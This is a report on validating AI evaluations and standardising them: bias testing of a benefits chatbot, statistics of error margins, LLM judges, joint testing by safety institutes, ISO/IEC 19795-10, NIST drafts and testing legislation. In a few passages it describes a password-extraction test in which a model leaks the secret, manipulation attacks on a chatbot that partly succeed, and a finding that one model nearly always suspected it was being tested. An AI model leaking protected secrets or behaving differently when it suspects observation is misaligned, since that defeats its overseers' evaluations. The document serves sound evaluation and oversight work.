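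Testers also need to ask the chatbot each question several times. They can reduce the randomness of its answers by lowering a setting called temperature, but the answers may vary even at zero because of how the provider's computers process requests, according to *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The ten-language exercise used results from a single run per language, after trial repeats in a few languages had looked consistent.

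### Planting known faults

Two caseworkers can agree perfectly and still be wrong because they rely on the same outdated rulebook. A stronger check is to run the test on systems with known faults, as the hosts of TrojAI did by planting Trojans in AI models.

For the benefits test, the host could build a simple reference program that looks up each case by number and returns the official answer, but replaces a random 10% of answers with wrong ones, whichever group the applicant belongs to. The test should find no gap between the groups. The host could then raise the error rate for non-native speakers alone. With 200 people in each group, a sound test should detect an increase to 20% about four times in five, but an increase to 15% only about one time in three. If the test misses the larger gap much more often than one time in five, the marking or the scoring is faulty.

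The agency also learns from these trials how small a gap the test can detect. But an invented mistake may be easier to spot than a real one, just as TrojAI's reliable triggers made its Trojans easier to detect, so the host would do better to copy mistakes from the agency's complaint files.

### Comparing the scores with other evidence

A test can pass all these checks and still be a poor measure of how well the chatbot serves people. Wallach and colleagues list several ways to detect this problem, each of which assesses a different kind of validity.

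A test has convergent validity if its scores agree with other trusted measures of the same thing. The host could have caseworkers interview a sample of users after real conversations and check whether the interviews show a similar gap between native and non-native speakers. Discriminant validity requires the scores to differ from measures of other things. If native speakers who type carelessly get answers just as bad as non-native speakers do, the test may be measuring how well the chatbot handles misspelling, and a spelling corrector might fix most of the problem.

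Predictive validity matters most to the agency. If the test finds the largest gap on questions about housing support, non-native speakers should also make more mistakes in their housing applications. A benefits agency has the records to check this, which a university or an AI company usually lacks. But the records omit people the chatbot wrongly told not to apply. To find them, the agency would have to contact a random sample of the chatbot's users, including those who never applied.

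Wallach and colleagues also include the consequences of using a test in its validation. An agency that has to report the gap could shrink it by diverting non-native speakers with difficult questions to a telephone queue. The score would improve while those people waited longer, so the host should track how many users in each group leave the chatbot without an answer.

### Stating the uncertainty

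The host has so far treated the chatbot's score as a single number. The NIST report *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (AI 800-3; Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two numbers that evaluators often confuse. Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on the exact questions in a test. Generalized accuracy is how well it would do on all the similar questions the test could have included.

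Two chatbots can have the same measured accuracy but very different margins of error. Suppose the host asks 50 benefits questions 20 times each, and both chatbots get 800 of the 1,000 answers right. The first always gets the same 40 questions right and the other 10 wrong, while the second has an 80% chance of getting any question right on each attempt.

| | Benchmark accuracy | Generalized accuracy |
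|---|---|---|
| Consistent chatbot | 80%, no variation | 80%, give or take 11 points |
| Variable chatbot | 80%, give or take 2.5 points | 80%, give or take 2.5 points |

Repeating the same 50 questions would give the consistent chatbot 80% again. A different set of 50 might happen to contain 15 questions that it always gets wrong, and its score would then be 70%. The margins come from two formulas:

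variance of benchmark accuracy = W ÷ (n × r)

variance of generalized accuracy = B ÷ n + W ÷ (n × r)

Here n is the number of questions, r is the number of attempts at each, B measures how much the chance of success varies between questions, and W measures how much the results vary when the chatbot repeats one question. The 95% margin is about twice the square root of the variance. Extra attempts reduce only the W term, so a host that wants to generalize has to write more questions. An evaluator who treated all 1,000 answers as independent would report a margin of 2.5 points for both chatbots.

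NIST explains in its summary of the report that a common shortcut, which bases the margin of error on the spread of scores across questions, is valid for generalized accuracy but gives too wide a margin for benchmark accuracy. Two models may therefore differ significantly on the questions in a test without good evidence that they differ on such questions in general.

#### What mixed models add

Keller and colleagues recommend considering a generalized linear mixed model, which other fields have long used but AI evaluators rarely do. For the benefits test it could be

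ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) = ability − difficulty − language penalty

where p is the chance of a right answer. The model estimates the chatbot's ability and the penalty for non-native users directly. It treats the difficulties of the questions as draws from a wider population of difficulties, and this mixture gives the method its name.

A simpler calculation shows why it helps to track which answers belong to the same case. Suppose the host tries 200 cases once in native and once in non-native wording. The chatbot gets 160 right in both versions, 20 right only in the native version, 8 right only in the non-native version and 12 wrong in both. It therefore scores 90% on native wording and 84% on non-native wording. If the host ignores the pairing, the 6-point gap has a margin of error of 6.6 points and could be due to chance. If the host compares the versions case by case, the margin falls to 5.1 points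 because hard cases affect both versions equally, and the gap is statistically significant. A mixed model uses the same pairing and can also handle repeated attempts and many chatbots at once.

Keller and colleagues tested the approach on 22 leading language models and three public benchmarks. Mixed models produced estimates of generalized accuracy similar to those from ordinary averages, but with narrower margins of error. The mixed models also estimated how hard each question was. In GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, the chemistry questions were especially hard for the language models, and the difficulty labels from the question writers poorly predicted which questions were hard for them. A host could use such estimates to find questions to recheck.

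The method can also separate B from W. Models averaged about 83% on two reasoning tasks, one about simple tables of penguin data and one about whether arguments were logically valid. On the table task, they were fairly consistent on each question but varied more between questions. On the logic task, the pattern was reversed. If a benefits agency's chatbot showed the first pattern, the agency should look for the topics it gets wrong. If it showed the second, the agency should worry that two people with the same question will get different advice.

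Some researchers already use mixed models to analyze fairness test results. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) used them for several benchmarks, including BBQ, and gave each prompt its own term because the AI systems had answered the same prompts repeatedly under different settings.

Mixed models need more assumptions than simple averages, though they offer some ways to check those assumptions. Neither mixed models nor bootstrapping can correct for a test whose questions all concern one topic, such as housing support.

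### Having other laboratories repeat the test

The last step is to have another team run the test and see whether they get the same result. The AI safety institutes of the United States, the United Kingdom and Singapore tried this in autumn 2024 with Llama 3.1 405B, an openly available model from Meta. Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) reports their scores on school mathematics (GSM8K) and on SQuAD2.0, a reading test that includes unanswerable questions.

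| Institute | GSM8K | SQuAD2.0 | Instructions for SQuAD2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 96.2% (89.9% before debugging) | 77.5% | Basic, with four worked examples |
| United Kingdom | 94.8% ± 0.6 | 73.3% ± 0.4 | Basic, with no examples |
| United States | 96.4% ± 0.5 | 82.7% ± 0.3 | Detailed, with step-by-step reasoning |

The mathematics scores first differed by more than five points, although all three teams had given the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. The teams shared their code, read one another's transcripts, and traced the difference to the limit on answer length and the software that extracted the final answer. Singapore's score rose by 6.3 points after these problems were fixed, though the British and American ranges still do not overlap.

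The 9.4-point difference on the reading test arose because the teams had deliberately written different instructions, and the Americans had spent extra time improving theirs. The highest score is closer to what the model can do with expert help, while the lowest may be closer to what an ordinary user gets. Both are valid, but a host has to say which it wants. The International Network now advises testers who tune their instructions to use separate questions for the final score.

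Both kinds of divergence could produce a false result in the benefits test. A chatbot might answer some non-native speakers in their own language, and software that searches for an English "yes" or "no" would then mark correct answers wrong. This is a realistic risk, since one model in the ten-language exercise answered half of the Cantonese prompts entirely in English.

UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* describes a third exercise, on AI agents, that looked at such details more systematically. Teams from the UK, the EU and Australia started from agreed settings on two public cybersecurity tests, with ten attempts per task, and then changed the settings. Raising the temperature made one model less accurate but hardly affected the other. Doubling the amount of text an agent could process or produce led to almost no extra successes. The agents had run into bugs in the test's virtual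 machines on 13% to 40% of the tasks they failed. Those tasks were still solvable, but the bugs may have lowered the scores.

Two institutes that test the same model together do not necessarily replicate each other's results. MLex's *US and UK AI safety institutes first joint test results* (2024) reports that the British and American institutes ran "separate but complementary tests" on a new version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in October 2024. For the two institutes' assessment of Kimi K3, CAISI (2026) published one combined set of results with error bars, so readers cannot compare one institute's scores with the other's. Joint testing of this kind saves effort and combines expertise, but it would not reveal a mistake like the one in Singapore's first mathematics score.

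### Validating an automated judge

Caseworkers cannot read hundreds of thousands of conversations, so testers often use another language model to score them. That model is also part of the measurement, so it needs its own validation.

In the ten-language exercise, the Japanese team compared a judge with human annotators on 400 answers from each of two models. The kappas below are calculated from the team's counts.

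| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable answers, according to humans | 81 | 30 |
| Of those, also unacceptable to the judge | 41 | 11 |
| Agreement | 90% | 95% |
| Kappa | 0.62 | 0.52 |

The judge agreed with the humans more often on the second model, but it identified a smaller share of that model's unacceptable answers. It never rejected an answer the humans accepted, so all its mistakes made the models look safer. Across all the datasets, the judge and the humans disagreed in 18.9% of cases for Japanese and 15.0% for Telugu.

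Judges often accepted an answer that began with a warning and then gave the harmful information. Others missed obvious failures. One French prompt told a model not to reveal the password "Delta012". The model replied that it could not reveal the password but could remind the user that it was not "Delta012", and the judge decided that the model had not revealed it.

Judges can also be unfair. One assessed a ballad about a gunslinger who uses illegal ammunition to defend a town. It objected to the Farsi version, whose hero had an Afghan name, but judged the English version, whose hero was called Caleb, differently. The versions differed in both language and name, so the example does not show which affected the judgment.

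Agents are even harder to judge. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports on the third joint exercise, in which two judges assessed whether agents had handled risky tasks safely. On average, one judge disagreed with humans in about 23% of cases and the other in about 28%, and in most languages they were too lenient. These figures may be too low, because the annotators could see the judges' verdicts before giving their own. After the previous exercise, the Japanese team had recommended hiding the verdicts.

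In other studies, agreement between model judges and humans varies with the task. *To Lie or Not to Lie* (2026) found that they typically agreed in over 85% of cases on whether a model had refused to write misinformation, though less often in Igbo. *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* (2025), a study of healthcare chatbots in Indian languages, required subtler ratings. It found a correlation of about 0.40 between its two model judges, but only 0.13 between the judges and humans. A second model judge is therefore a poor substitute for a person, since two models may share blind spots.

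One of the studies covered in *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) found a kappa of only 0.31 between an LLM judge and humans when they graded single answers, but the two ranked the models in similar orders. Similar rankings may be enough for a leaderboard, but not for the benefits test. If the chatbot gives wrong answers to 10% of native speakers and 20% of non-native speakers, a judge that catches all the errors in the first group and half of those in the second will report 10% for both.

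The host can correct for this by having people mark a random sample from each group:

corrected error rate = judge's rate on all conversations + (humans' rate − judge's rate) on the sample

Suppose the judge finds errors in 10% of 5,000 non-native conversations. On a sample of 400, it again finds errors in 10%, but humans find them in 20%. Adding the 10-point gap to the judge's overall rate gives a corrected rate of 20%, with a margin of about 3 points. The 400 human verdicts alone would have given a margin of about 4 points, so a judge this lenient saves little work. This correction is an example of prediction-powered inference, which the International Network suggests for automated marking.

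Correcting how answers are marked does not help if the chatbot behaves differently during the test than in normal use. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that one new model nearly always considered that it might be in a test.

### The steps that public testbeds skip

Public testbeds have done best at the validation steps they can complete with their own staff and data. NIST knows who is in its face photographs and which TrojAI models it sabotaged, so it can check results against known answers. AITE publishes margins of error, unlike the ARIA pilot. In the joint exercises, native speakers checked the translations. Replication has started, but mainly on existing public benchmarks.

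The government bodies that host these testbeds have mostly skipped the validation steps that depend on other people. They have published little evidence that a chatbot's test score predicts what happens to its users, or that affected groups helped to define what a fairness test should measure. The International Network's advice does not fill this gap, because it covers existing automated tests, mainly of ability. It leaves out how to build a test, how to interpret the results, and how to measure what a model tends to do rather than what it can do.

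Checking predictions requires access to records and perhaps a year of waiting. Planting faults in a reference chatbot to see whether the test detects them requires neither, and a small team could probably do it in a few weeks. A host that publishes a fairness score without trying this cannot say whether its test would have detected an unfair system.

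## Turning tests into shared and maintained standards

Other laboratories can use a validated test only if somebody writes down the method and keeps the data and software working. Writing a standard can take years, and the test needs maintenance for as long as laboratories use it. Face recognition is the clearest example of this process, because work on differences between demographic groups in that field has gone from public testbeds to an international standard.

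### From a NIST study to ISO/IEC 19795-10

*Quantifying biometric system performance variation across demographic groups* (ISO/IEC 19795-10, 2024) sets rules for testing whether a biometric system works equally well for different groups of people. ISO and IEC are organisations through which national standards bodies agree on common technical rules.

NIST influenced the standard but did not start the work alone. Grother and colleagues' December 2019 study of 189 algorithms took the term "demographic differential" from a technical report that ISO was already preparing. ISO registered the project for the standard in August 2020. In March 2022, NIST was still doing most of the world's testing of this kind, according to Biometric Update's *Standard for measuring face biometrics bias coming*.

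NIST's clearest contribution was its data. By 2021, researchers had proposed two rival ways to condense group differences into one number. The Swiss institute Idiap subtracted one group's error rates from another's, while NIST divided one by the other. *Fairness, Demographic Differentials, and ISO 19795-10 Updates* (Vemury and Howard, 2022) describes how a team at the Maryland Test Facility compared the two methods. The team needed both kinds of error rate for many algorithms, broken down by group at a fixed threshold, and copied them by hand from an annex to NIST's 2019 study.

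Both measures had faults. False matches are usually much rarer than false non-matches, so they barely affect a measure based on subtraction. If one group has a false match rate of 0.001% and another has 0.1%, the second rate is 100 times the first, but the difference is only 0.099 percentage points. The difference between false non-match rates of 1% and 2% would count about ten times as much. Division avoids this problem, but the result has no upper limit and is undefined when a group has no errors. The team therefore proposed the Gini coefficient, which avoids these problems.

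Because software can be equally inaccurate for every group, the team also considered accuracy. It eliminated every algorithm that another one beat on both accuracy and fairness, which reduced 127 candidates to nine. One of the nine, from Intellifusion, missed 0.38% of true matches and scored 0.37 for inequality. Another, from Didglobal, missed only 0.22% but scored 0.54, so a buyer choosing between them would still have to decide whether accuracy or fairness mattered more.

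In 2022, NIST published a draft comparison of summary measures of biometric bias. According to Biometric Update's *NIST seeks feedback on measurement of biometric bias*, NIST favoured dividing the worst group's error rate by the geometric mean of all the groups' rates. At the time, the company Corsight was advertising equal false match rates for the Black and white men and women in NIST's test. On NIST's measure, its worst group's rate was about 21 times the geometric mean. Both figures could be correct because NIST also tested other groups, but a vendor that can choose its own measure can usually find one that makes its product look fair.

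The final standard includes both the Gini coefficient and NIST's preferred ratio. It treats false positives and false negatives separately, as Patrick Grother's team at NIST had done, and puts scores that combine them in an optional annex. Two scientists from the Maryland Test Facility edited the standard. Biometric Update's *International standard for biometric bias measurement unanimously approved* lists Grother and a scientist from Idemia, which sells face recognition software, among the contributors.

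The standard requires testers to write a plan before they begin, naming the groups, the measures, the size of difference they want to detect and the number of people they need. This reduces the risk, present in NIST's ARIA pilot, that testers will choose convenient questions afterwards. Testers should also not guess people's ethnicity or gender from the photographs used in the test, because a distorting lens could affect both the guess and the match and create a false link between them.

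The standard does not set an acceptable difference between groups. Regulators and buyers can set their own limits, so two police forces could both follow it and reach opposite decisions about the same software. The standard also does not cover software that estimates age or emotion, or explain how to find the cause of a difference.

Reviewers made 309 comments on the first four drafts. The standard was published in October 2024, more than four years after ISO registered the project and almost five years after NIST's study. Work on a revision began less than four months later, on January 20, 2025, according to *Quantifying biometric system performance variation across demographic groups*, a project page from DIN, the German standards body. ISO still sells the 25-page first edition, which costs 135 Swiss francs.

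### NIST's drafts for other kinds of AI

Face recognition tests were relatively easy to standardise because testers already agreed on what counts as an error. NIST's guidance for language models and other AI systems is much less advanced.

| Document | Subject | Latest stage |
|---|---|---|
| AI 800-2 | Automated benchmarks for language models | Draft, January 2026; comments closed March 31 |
| Zero draft on AI testing | Terms and general process | Outline, 2025; no full draft by July 30, 2026 |
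| Zero draft on documentation | Public information about models and datasets | Draft, July 2026; comments closed September 16 |
| AI 200-2, TEVV-Athlon | Building a custom assessment | Draft, August 2026; comments closed October 6 |

#### Automated benchmarks

NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) introduces AI 800-2, which covers how to choose a benchmark, run it, and analyse and report the results. It is voluntary and aimed mainly at technical staff. AI 800-3, the statistical report described earlier, covers margins of error in much more detail.

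AI 800-2 is mainly about what models can do. Its introduction says many of its practices also apply to properties such as robustness, but researchers at Princeton University urged NIST to go further and make reliability a main objective of evaluation.

Other bodies are already relying on the draft. In July 2026, NAAIMES (2026), the international network of government AI institutes, referred readers to AI 800-2 for advice on testing agents. This is understandable because people need advice now, but anyone who follows the draft should record which version they used in case NIST changes it.

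NIST has meanwhile moved on to other kinds of evaluation. In *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), published on November 24, it asks for comments on a draft about measuring uplift, the extra ability people gain from using AI.

#### The zero drafts

A zero draft is a detailed proposal that NIST writes before a standards committee starts work. The usual standards process is slow, and many of the people affected by AI never take part in it. NIST hopes to help with both problems by collecting comments from anyone, without requiring them to join a committee. Dunietz's *AI Standards Zero Drafts* explains that the zero drafts pilot covers two of the four topics NIST first offered.

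NIST's *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing* (2025) outlines a proposed standard on test, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV). It distinguishes four terms that people often mix up. Evaluation is the general term for judging whether a system meets a set of criteria. Verification checks a system against its specification, and validation checks whether it meets the needs of a particular use. Testing is one method of evaluation that measures something by a fixed, repeatable procedure.

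For the benefits chatbot described earlier, verification might confirm that it answers in all the languages listed in the contract. The chatbot could easily pass that check and still fail validation, which would have to establish whether claimants who speak those languages get the help they need.

After NIST finishes a zero draft, the draft goes to INCITS/AI, a private-sector-led committee that represents the United States in international AI standards work. If INCITS/AI proposes the draft as a new project and the international committee accepts it, national delegations can rewrite it as they like. NIST does not expect to maintain the document after that, and will have no more influence than an ordinary contributor.

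If the international committee took as long as the one that wrote ISO/IEC 19795-10, a project that began in January 2027 would produce a standard about four years later, in roughly March 2031. A good zero draft might shorten this, but there is no evidence yet from NIST's pilot that it would. NIST announced the pilot in March 2025, and 16 months later it had a full draft on documentation but only an outline on testing.

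#### The TEVV-Athlon

NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) describes a four-stage method for turning an organisation's objectives into a custom assessment, called a TEVV-Athlon. The assessment consists of "events" and "tools", which produce data on "blocks", which relate to the concepts the organisation wants to measure.

For the benefits chatbot, one event might be a session in which volunteers ask about invented cases, and another might be an attempt to trick the chatbot into revealing personal data. The tools might include a questionnaire and a program that checks answers against the rules. One block could hold the data on whether people understood the advice. Several events could supply evidence for the same block.

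The method should work for anything from a simple statistical model to an agent. But with this flexibility, two agencies may build different TEVV-Athlons for similar chatbots, and nobody will be able to compare the results. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) presents custom evaluation as an alternative to "one-size-fits-all tests", but uniform tests make results easier to compare.

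### Should a framework name the tests?

NIST argues that AI testing methods are changing too quickly to standardise in detail, so its outline leaves specific methods to an appendix. Business groups mostly like this approach. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce praised voluntary standards for leaving room for rapid technical change, and TechNet (2025), which represents technology executives, welcomed a framework that does not mandate particular methods.

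A company can follow such a framework and still choose an easy test. Suppose two firms both report that they tested a chatbot for robustness. One added a few spelling mistakes to the test questions, and the other paid experts to attack the chatbot for a month. Both may have set objectives, documented their methods and reported their results as the framework advises, but a buyer would learn much more from the second firm's results.

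TechNet later made much the same point in its own letter, writing that it is not enough to say a model should be "robust" or "fair". It asked for a library of mathematically defined measures for organisations to choose from. It also wanted NIST to move deliberate attacks from the appendix into the main text and make them a core step for high-risk systems. The industry's position is therefore less uniform than its praise for flexibility suggests, since companies that sell AI also buy it, and buyers benefit from common measures.

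The Frontier Model Forum (2025), a non-profit supported by leading AI companies, asked for separate guidance on general-purpose AI. A program that detects pneumonia in X-rays has a narrow range of inputs and outputs, so testers can specify what to check. Testers cannot list everything people might ask a chatbot to do. This is a good reason not to rely on one fixed test for chatbots, but a weaker reason to avoid fixed tests for particular uses, such as advising people on benefits.

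In the National Fair Housing Alliance's *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), civil rights groups praised AI 800-2 for trying to make evaluations more valid and easier to reproduce, and said they too hoped NIST would expand the work.

ISO/IEC 19795-10 fixes the measures and the contents of the report but lets each tester choose the groups, the threshold and the acceptable difference. A standard for chatbots could similarly require testers to publish the number of questions, the number of attempts at each, the exact instructions and the margin of error. A firm could still choose an easy test, but readers could see that choice in the report.

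### Shared software

Even a detailed written method leaves many small decisions to the person who programs it. Free testing software lets laboratories share those decisions too.

The UK's AI Security Institute released Inspect, a framework for evaluating AI models, in 2024. An evaluation in Inspect has a dataset of questions, a "solver" that controls how the model works on them, and a "scorer" that marks the answers. A tester can change one part and keep the others. The three government institutes that tested Llama 3.1 found that differences in the solver or the scorer can change the result even when the questions are identical.

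Singapore has two main testing tools. AI Verify, which dates from 2022, combines automated tests of conventional machine learning models with checks on how a company manages its AI. Moonshot, released in 2024, runs benchmarks on language models and helps testers attack them to find weaknesses. As with NIST's Dioptra, anyone can run these tools privately and decide which results to publish.

#### Luxembourg's Sandbox Configurator

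*The AI Assessment Sandbox Configurator* (Buscemi, Castignani and colleagues, 2026) describes software for regulatory sandboxes. The supervising authority may need evidence from several testing tools, and the lawyers, engineers and officials involved must be able to read it.

The researchers set 11 requirements for such software. It should work with outside tools, accept new tests as plug-ins, and let users choose tests to suit each product. Its code should be open, and it should run on the company's own computers so that a hospital, for example, can keep its data on site. To handle results, it needs a common data format, automatic reports, and displays suited to each kind of user. The other three requirements concern security: access controls, a log that reveals tampering, and protection against intruders.

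Buscemi and colleagues consider AI Verify the existing tool closest in purpose to their own, but they found no documented way for it to combine results from arbitrary outside tools. They compared the tools, including their own, against requirements they wrote themselves, so the comparison is more useful as a list of features than as a ranking.

A user of the Configurator first completes a questionnaire about the AI system, and a language model turns the answers into a standard profile. The model sometimes assigns a system to the wrong sector or leaves out groups that the system affects, so the user should check the profile. The user then picks tests from a catalogue and decides who can see which results. The catalogue has ten plug-ins so far, covering conventional machine learning and the safety and robustness of language models, including bias.

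In a pilot, the team helped test an Italian start-up's chatbot, which guides companies through data protection assessments in three languages. A "non-trivial proportion" of attempts to manipulate the chatbot succeeded. Its developers added safeguards, a second run showed an improvement, and the organisers attached the results to their official report. The pilot used the common data format, the displays and the report generator, but not the tamper-evident log or the component that runs tests, so the team ran the tests separately and imported the results.

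The catalogue also creates a conflict of interest, because a company that influences the choice of tests can leave out the ones its product would fail. The Configurator lists the selected tests in the final report, so the authority can see what is missing. The authority can also require a minimum set of tests, which seems to be the better protection because a busy official may not notice an omission.

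#### Why results from different tools are hard to compare

Some tools differ only in how they format results. One may report that 20% of attacks on a chatbot succeeded, while another reports the same result as a robustness score of 0.8. A common data format can deal with this by recording each measure's unit, range and formula.

Other differences come from what the tools measure. ISO/IEC gives an example in which the error rates for two groups are 10% and 20% in one case and 1% and 3% in another. The first gap is larger by subtraction (10 points against 2), but the second is larger by division (a factor of 3 against 2). Users cannot tell which system is fairer if a tool stores only the final number, but anyone can calculate both the difference and the ratio if it stores the error rate for each group.

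Sometimes one tool's results cannot be converted for comparison with another's. Suppose a chatbot gives in to each attack 10% of the time. A tool that tries each attack once will report a success rate of about 10%. A tool that tries each attack five times and counts any success will report about 41% (1 − 0.9⁵) if the attempts are independent. They may not be, because a chatbot may always resist some attacks and always give in to others. To compare the results, someone would then have to run the first tool again with five attempts per attack.

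Buscemi and colleagues checked that results from all ten plug-ins fit their data format without losing information. The shared format allows the results to be stored and displayed together, but two plug-ins designed to measure bias may still measure different things, as Desai's team found with existing bias benchmarks.

### Keeping a test up to date

A test can get worse even if nobody changes it. For example, judges in TREC, NIST's long-running contest for search systems, cannot read every document, so they normally read only those that at least one competing system ranked highly. The rest count as irrelevant. Years later, a better system may find good documents that no judge has read. If it returns ten documents, of which judges approved six, rejected one and never read three, it scores 60%, although the true figure could be as high as 90%.

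TREC handles this by setting new queries and judging new results each year, while keeping the old collections for comparison. It also closes contests, including its question-answering track, which ran from 1999 to 2007, and its Fair Ranking track, which ran from 2019 to 2022. Researchers can still use the data from a closed track, but they know nobody is updating it.

CrowS-Pairs, the flawed test of stereotypes, lacks this kind of maintenance. Its download page carries a warning, but researchers who already have a copy or get the test through another tool may never see it.

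StrongREJECT, the test of resistance to manipulation that Buscemi's team used in the Luxembourg pilot, has changed in a more orderly way. Its original code repository is now marked as out of date and directs users to a newer one. Buscemi's team cites the old repository and notes the change. Anyone repeating the pilot needs to know which version the team ran, because a newer version could give the same chatbot a different score.

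#### Corrections and version numbers

Suppose a host finds 20 wrong answers in the key to a 1,000-question test. A model had scored 85.0%, losing marks on 17 of those 20 questions for correct answers. If its marks on the other three don't change, its corrected score is 86.7%. A reader who doesn't know about the correction might think the model had improved.

The host should therefore give the corrected test a new version number, publish a list of changes and rescore the old answers. Rescoring takes little work if the host has kept the answers, because it doesn't need to run the models again. NIST similarly includes the year of the edition in the number of its draft guide to attacks on AI, SP 2400-102e2026 (NIST, 2026), so a tester can cite the exact edition.

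Anyone who uses the test should be able to report an error, and the host should publish its decision.

#### Replacing questions without losing the trend

Replacing all the questions at once would make old and new scores hard to compare. School examiners often keep some questions from one year to the next, and hosts of AI tests can do the same. Suppose a host replaces 250 of its 1,000 questions. Last year's best model scored 80% on the old test, and this year's best scores 84% on the new one. Each model answered 600 of the 750 shared questions correctly, so this year's model must have answered 240 of the 250 new questions correctly, or 96%.

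The two models did equally well on the shared questions, so there is little evidence of progress. The new questions were probably easier. The host can check by running last year's model on them, if the model is still available. Comparing the models on the shared questions works only if those questions have stayed secret.

A host that replaces a quarter of its questions each year will replace the whole test in four years. Faster replacement protects better against leaks, but it costs more and leaves fewer shared questions for comparison.

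#### Who pays

Grants usually pay for building a test, but maintenance costs continue for years. TREC has had the support of a permanent agency, while the Configurator depends on European and national project funding. The Configurator's own team currently maintains all ten plug-ins, and Buscemi and colleagues write that this arrangement will not last as the catalogue grows.

The team plans to let outside developers keep plug-ins in their own repositories, with a badge for those that pass a published set of checks. This would spread the work, but a plug-in that passed in 2026 might no longer work properly in 2028. The badge should therefore expire unless someone repeats the checks. The team has not decided who would confirm that a plug-in tests what a particular law requires.

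### Europe's unfinished standards

The EU needs detailed standards more urgently than the United States because its AI Act sets legal requirements for accuracy, robustness and the handling of bias in high-risk systems. A company that follows a "harmonised" standard, which the EU has formally recognised, is presumed to meet the requirements that the standard covers. Without one, the company has to work out for itself how much robustness is enough and how to prove it.

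In 2023, the European Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to produce these standards by April 2025, but they missed the deadline. Buscemi, Simonetto and colleagues noted in *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes* (2025) that no harmonised standards had yet appeared. In October 2026, Buscemi and colleagues were still waiting for the final versions before they could fully adapt their software to Europe's formal product checks.

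Much of the delay seems to come from the size and novelty of the task. The Commission asked for standards on ten subjects, and national delegations have to agree on the text. They could not simply copy existing international standards, because many of those help an organisation manage risks to its own goals, while the AI Act is meant to protect the health, safety and rights of other people, such as applicants a hiring tool rejects.

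A company could hardly prove that it had met a legal requirement by following a flexible framework like NIST's, which names no test. ISO/IEC 19795-10 would help measure group differences in face recognition, but somebody would still have to decide how large a difference the law allows. Public testbeds could help a committee choose among candidate tests by first running them on many systems, as the Maryland team did with NIST's data.

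### A checklist for a maintained community test

Before other laboratories rely on a shared test, its host should be able to answer these questions:

- What exactly does the test measure, and for which uses is it unsuitable?
- Which version of the data, instructions, software and scoring rule produced each score?
- Can a laboratory that did not build the test run it and get the same result?
- Does the host publish group-by-group results and margins of error, or only a total?
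- Where can users report a mistake, and how soon will they get an answer?
- How many questions will the host replace each year, and how many will it keep for comparison?
- Has anyone recently run the test on a system with known faults?
- What would lead the host to retire the test, such as a leak or near-perfect scores from most systems?
- After retirement, where will the old data stay, and will everyone who downloads it see a warning?
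- Who will pay for the next three years of maintenance, and who will take over if the money runs out?

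## Who mandates, pays for and controls the testbeds

A shared test needs a host with legal authority, money and staff for many years, and whoever provides these can influence what the host measures. In the United States, the executive branch makes most decisions, while Congress is considering bills that would put some of them into law. The European Union has written several testing duties into law but has been slow to carry them out.

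### The TEST AI Act

The U.S. Senate's *TEST AI Act of 2025* (2025) is mainly about developing tests, unlike the earlier plans by Huang and the Task Force. Three Democrats and two Republicans introduced the bill on May 7, 2025. Under it, NIST would run a pilot programme with the Department of Energy to find out whether testbeds are a practical way to develop measurement standards for the AI systems that federal agencies use.

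| Step | Deadline in the bill | Latest day after the bill becomes law |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement giving NIST access to Energy Department staff and facilities | 180 days after the bill becomes law | 180 |
| Working group of up to ten members | 90 days after the agreement | 270 |
| Strategy for measurement standards, to be made public | One year after the group forms | 635 |
| Testbeds to demonstrate the work | Two years after the bill becomes law | 730 |
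| Report to Congress | 180 days after the first demonstration | 910, if the demonstration is on time |

If everyone took all the time allowed, NIST would have 95 days to turn the strategy into working testbeds. NIST took about a year to publish the results of ARIA's small pilot, so the schedule is realistic only if the working group finishes early or NIST starts building before it has the strategy.

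Officials from Commerce, Energy and NIST would hold three of the ten seats and choose the other members from companies and universities. The bill reserves no seat for civil rights groups or for people who depend on the agencies' services, so the benefits claimants in the earlier example would have no guaranteed say in what counts as serving them well. It also bars citizens of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran, which would rule out some researchers at American universities.

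The strategy has to cover eight properties, including reliability, security, privacy and "data bias". The list doesn't name robustness, but reliability and the "bounds for applicability" of a system cover much of it. "Data bias" is narrower than fairness, since a camera that under-exposes dark skin treats people unequally even if developers trained its software on balanced data. The sponsors probably meant something broader, because the summary in the Office of Senator Dick Durbin's *Durbin, Luján Introduce Bipartisan Legislation To Improve AI Testing* (2025) uses the word "bias" without "data".

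The bill provides no money, so NIST would have to pay for the pilot from its existing budget unless Congress funded it separately. The report in which NIST could state its funding needs would come only after the first demonstration.

Four of the five sponsors lead the Senate's National Labs Caucus, which helps explain the Energy Department's role. Its laboratories have powerful computers and staff with security clearances, both of which NIST could use. But the two agencies already work together. According to NIST, the Energy Department belongs to a task force that tests AI models for national security risks. In August, NIST (2026) announced that it had joined the Genesis Mission, a national programme led by the Energy Department to speed up science with AI. The bill would add deadlines, a public strategy and a legal duty to consider bias.

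#### What happens in January

The bill has not advanced past introduction, the only action listed in the American Institute of Physics' *Testing and Evaluation Systems for Trusted Artificial Intelligence (TEST) AI Act*. PolicyRisk's *TEST AI Act of 2025* gives the same status. In late September 2026, News From The States' *'Dumbfounds us all'* (2026) described Congress as unlikely to act on AI before the midterm elections, except perhaps on electricity costs.

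The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and any bill that has not become law by then lapses. Supporters of the TEST AI Act would then have to reintroduce it, start over in committee, and find a new sponsor to replace Durbin, who is retiring.

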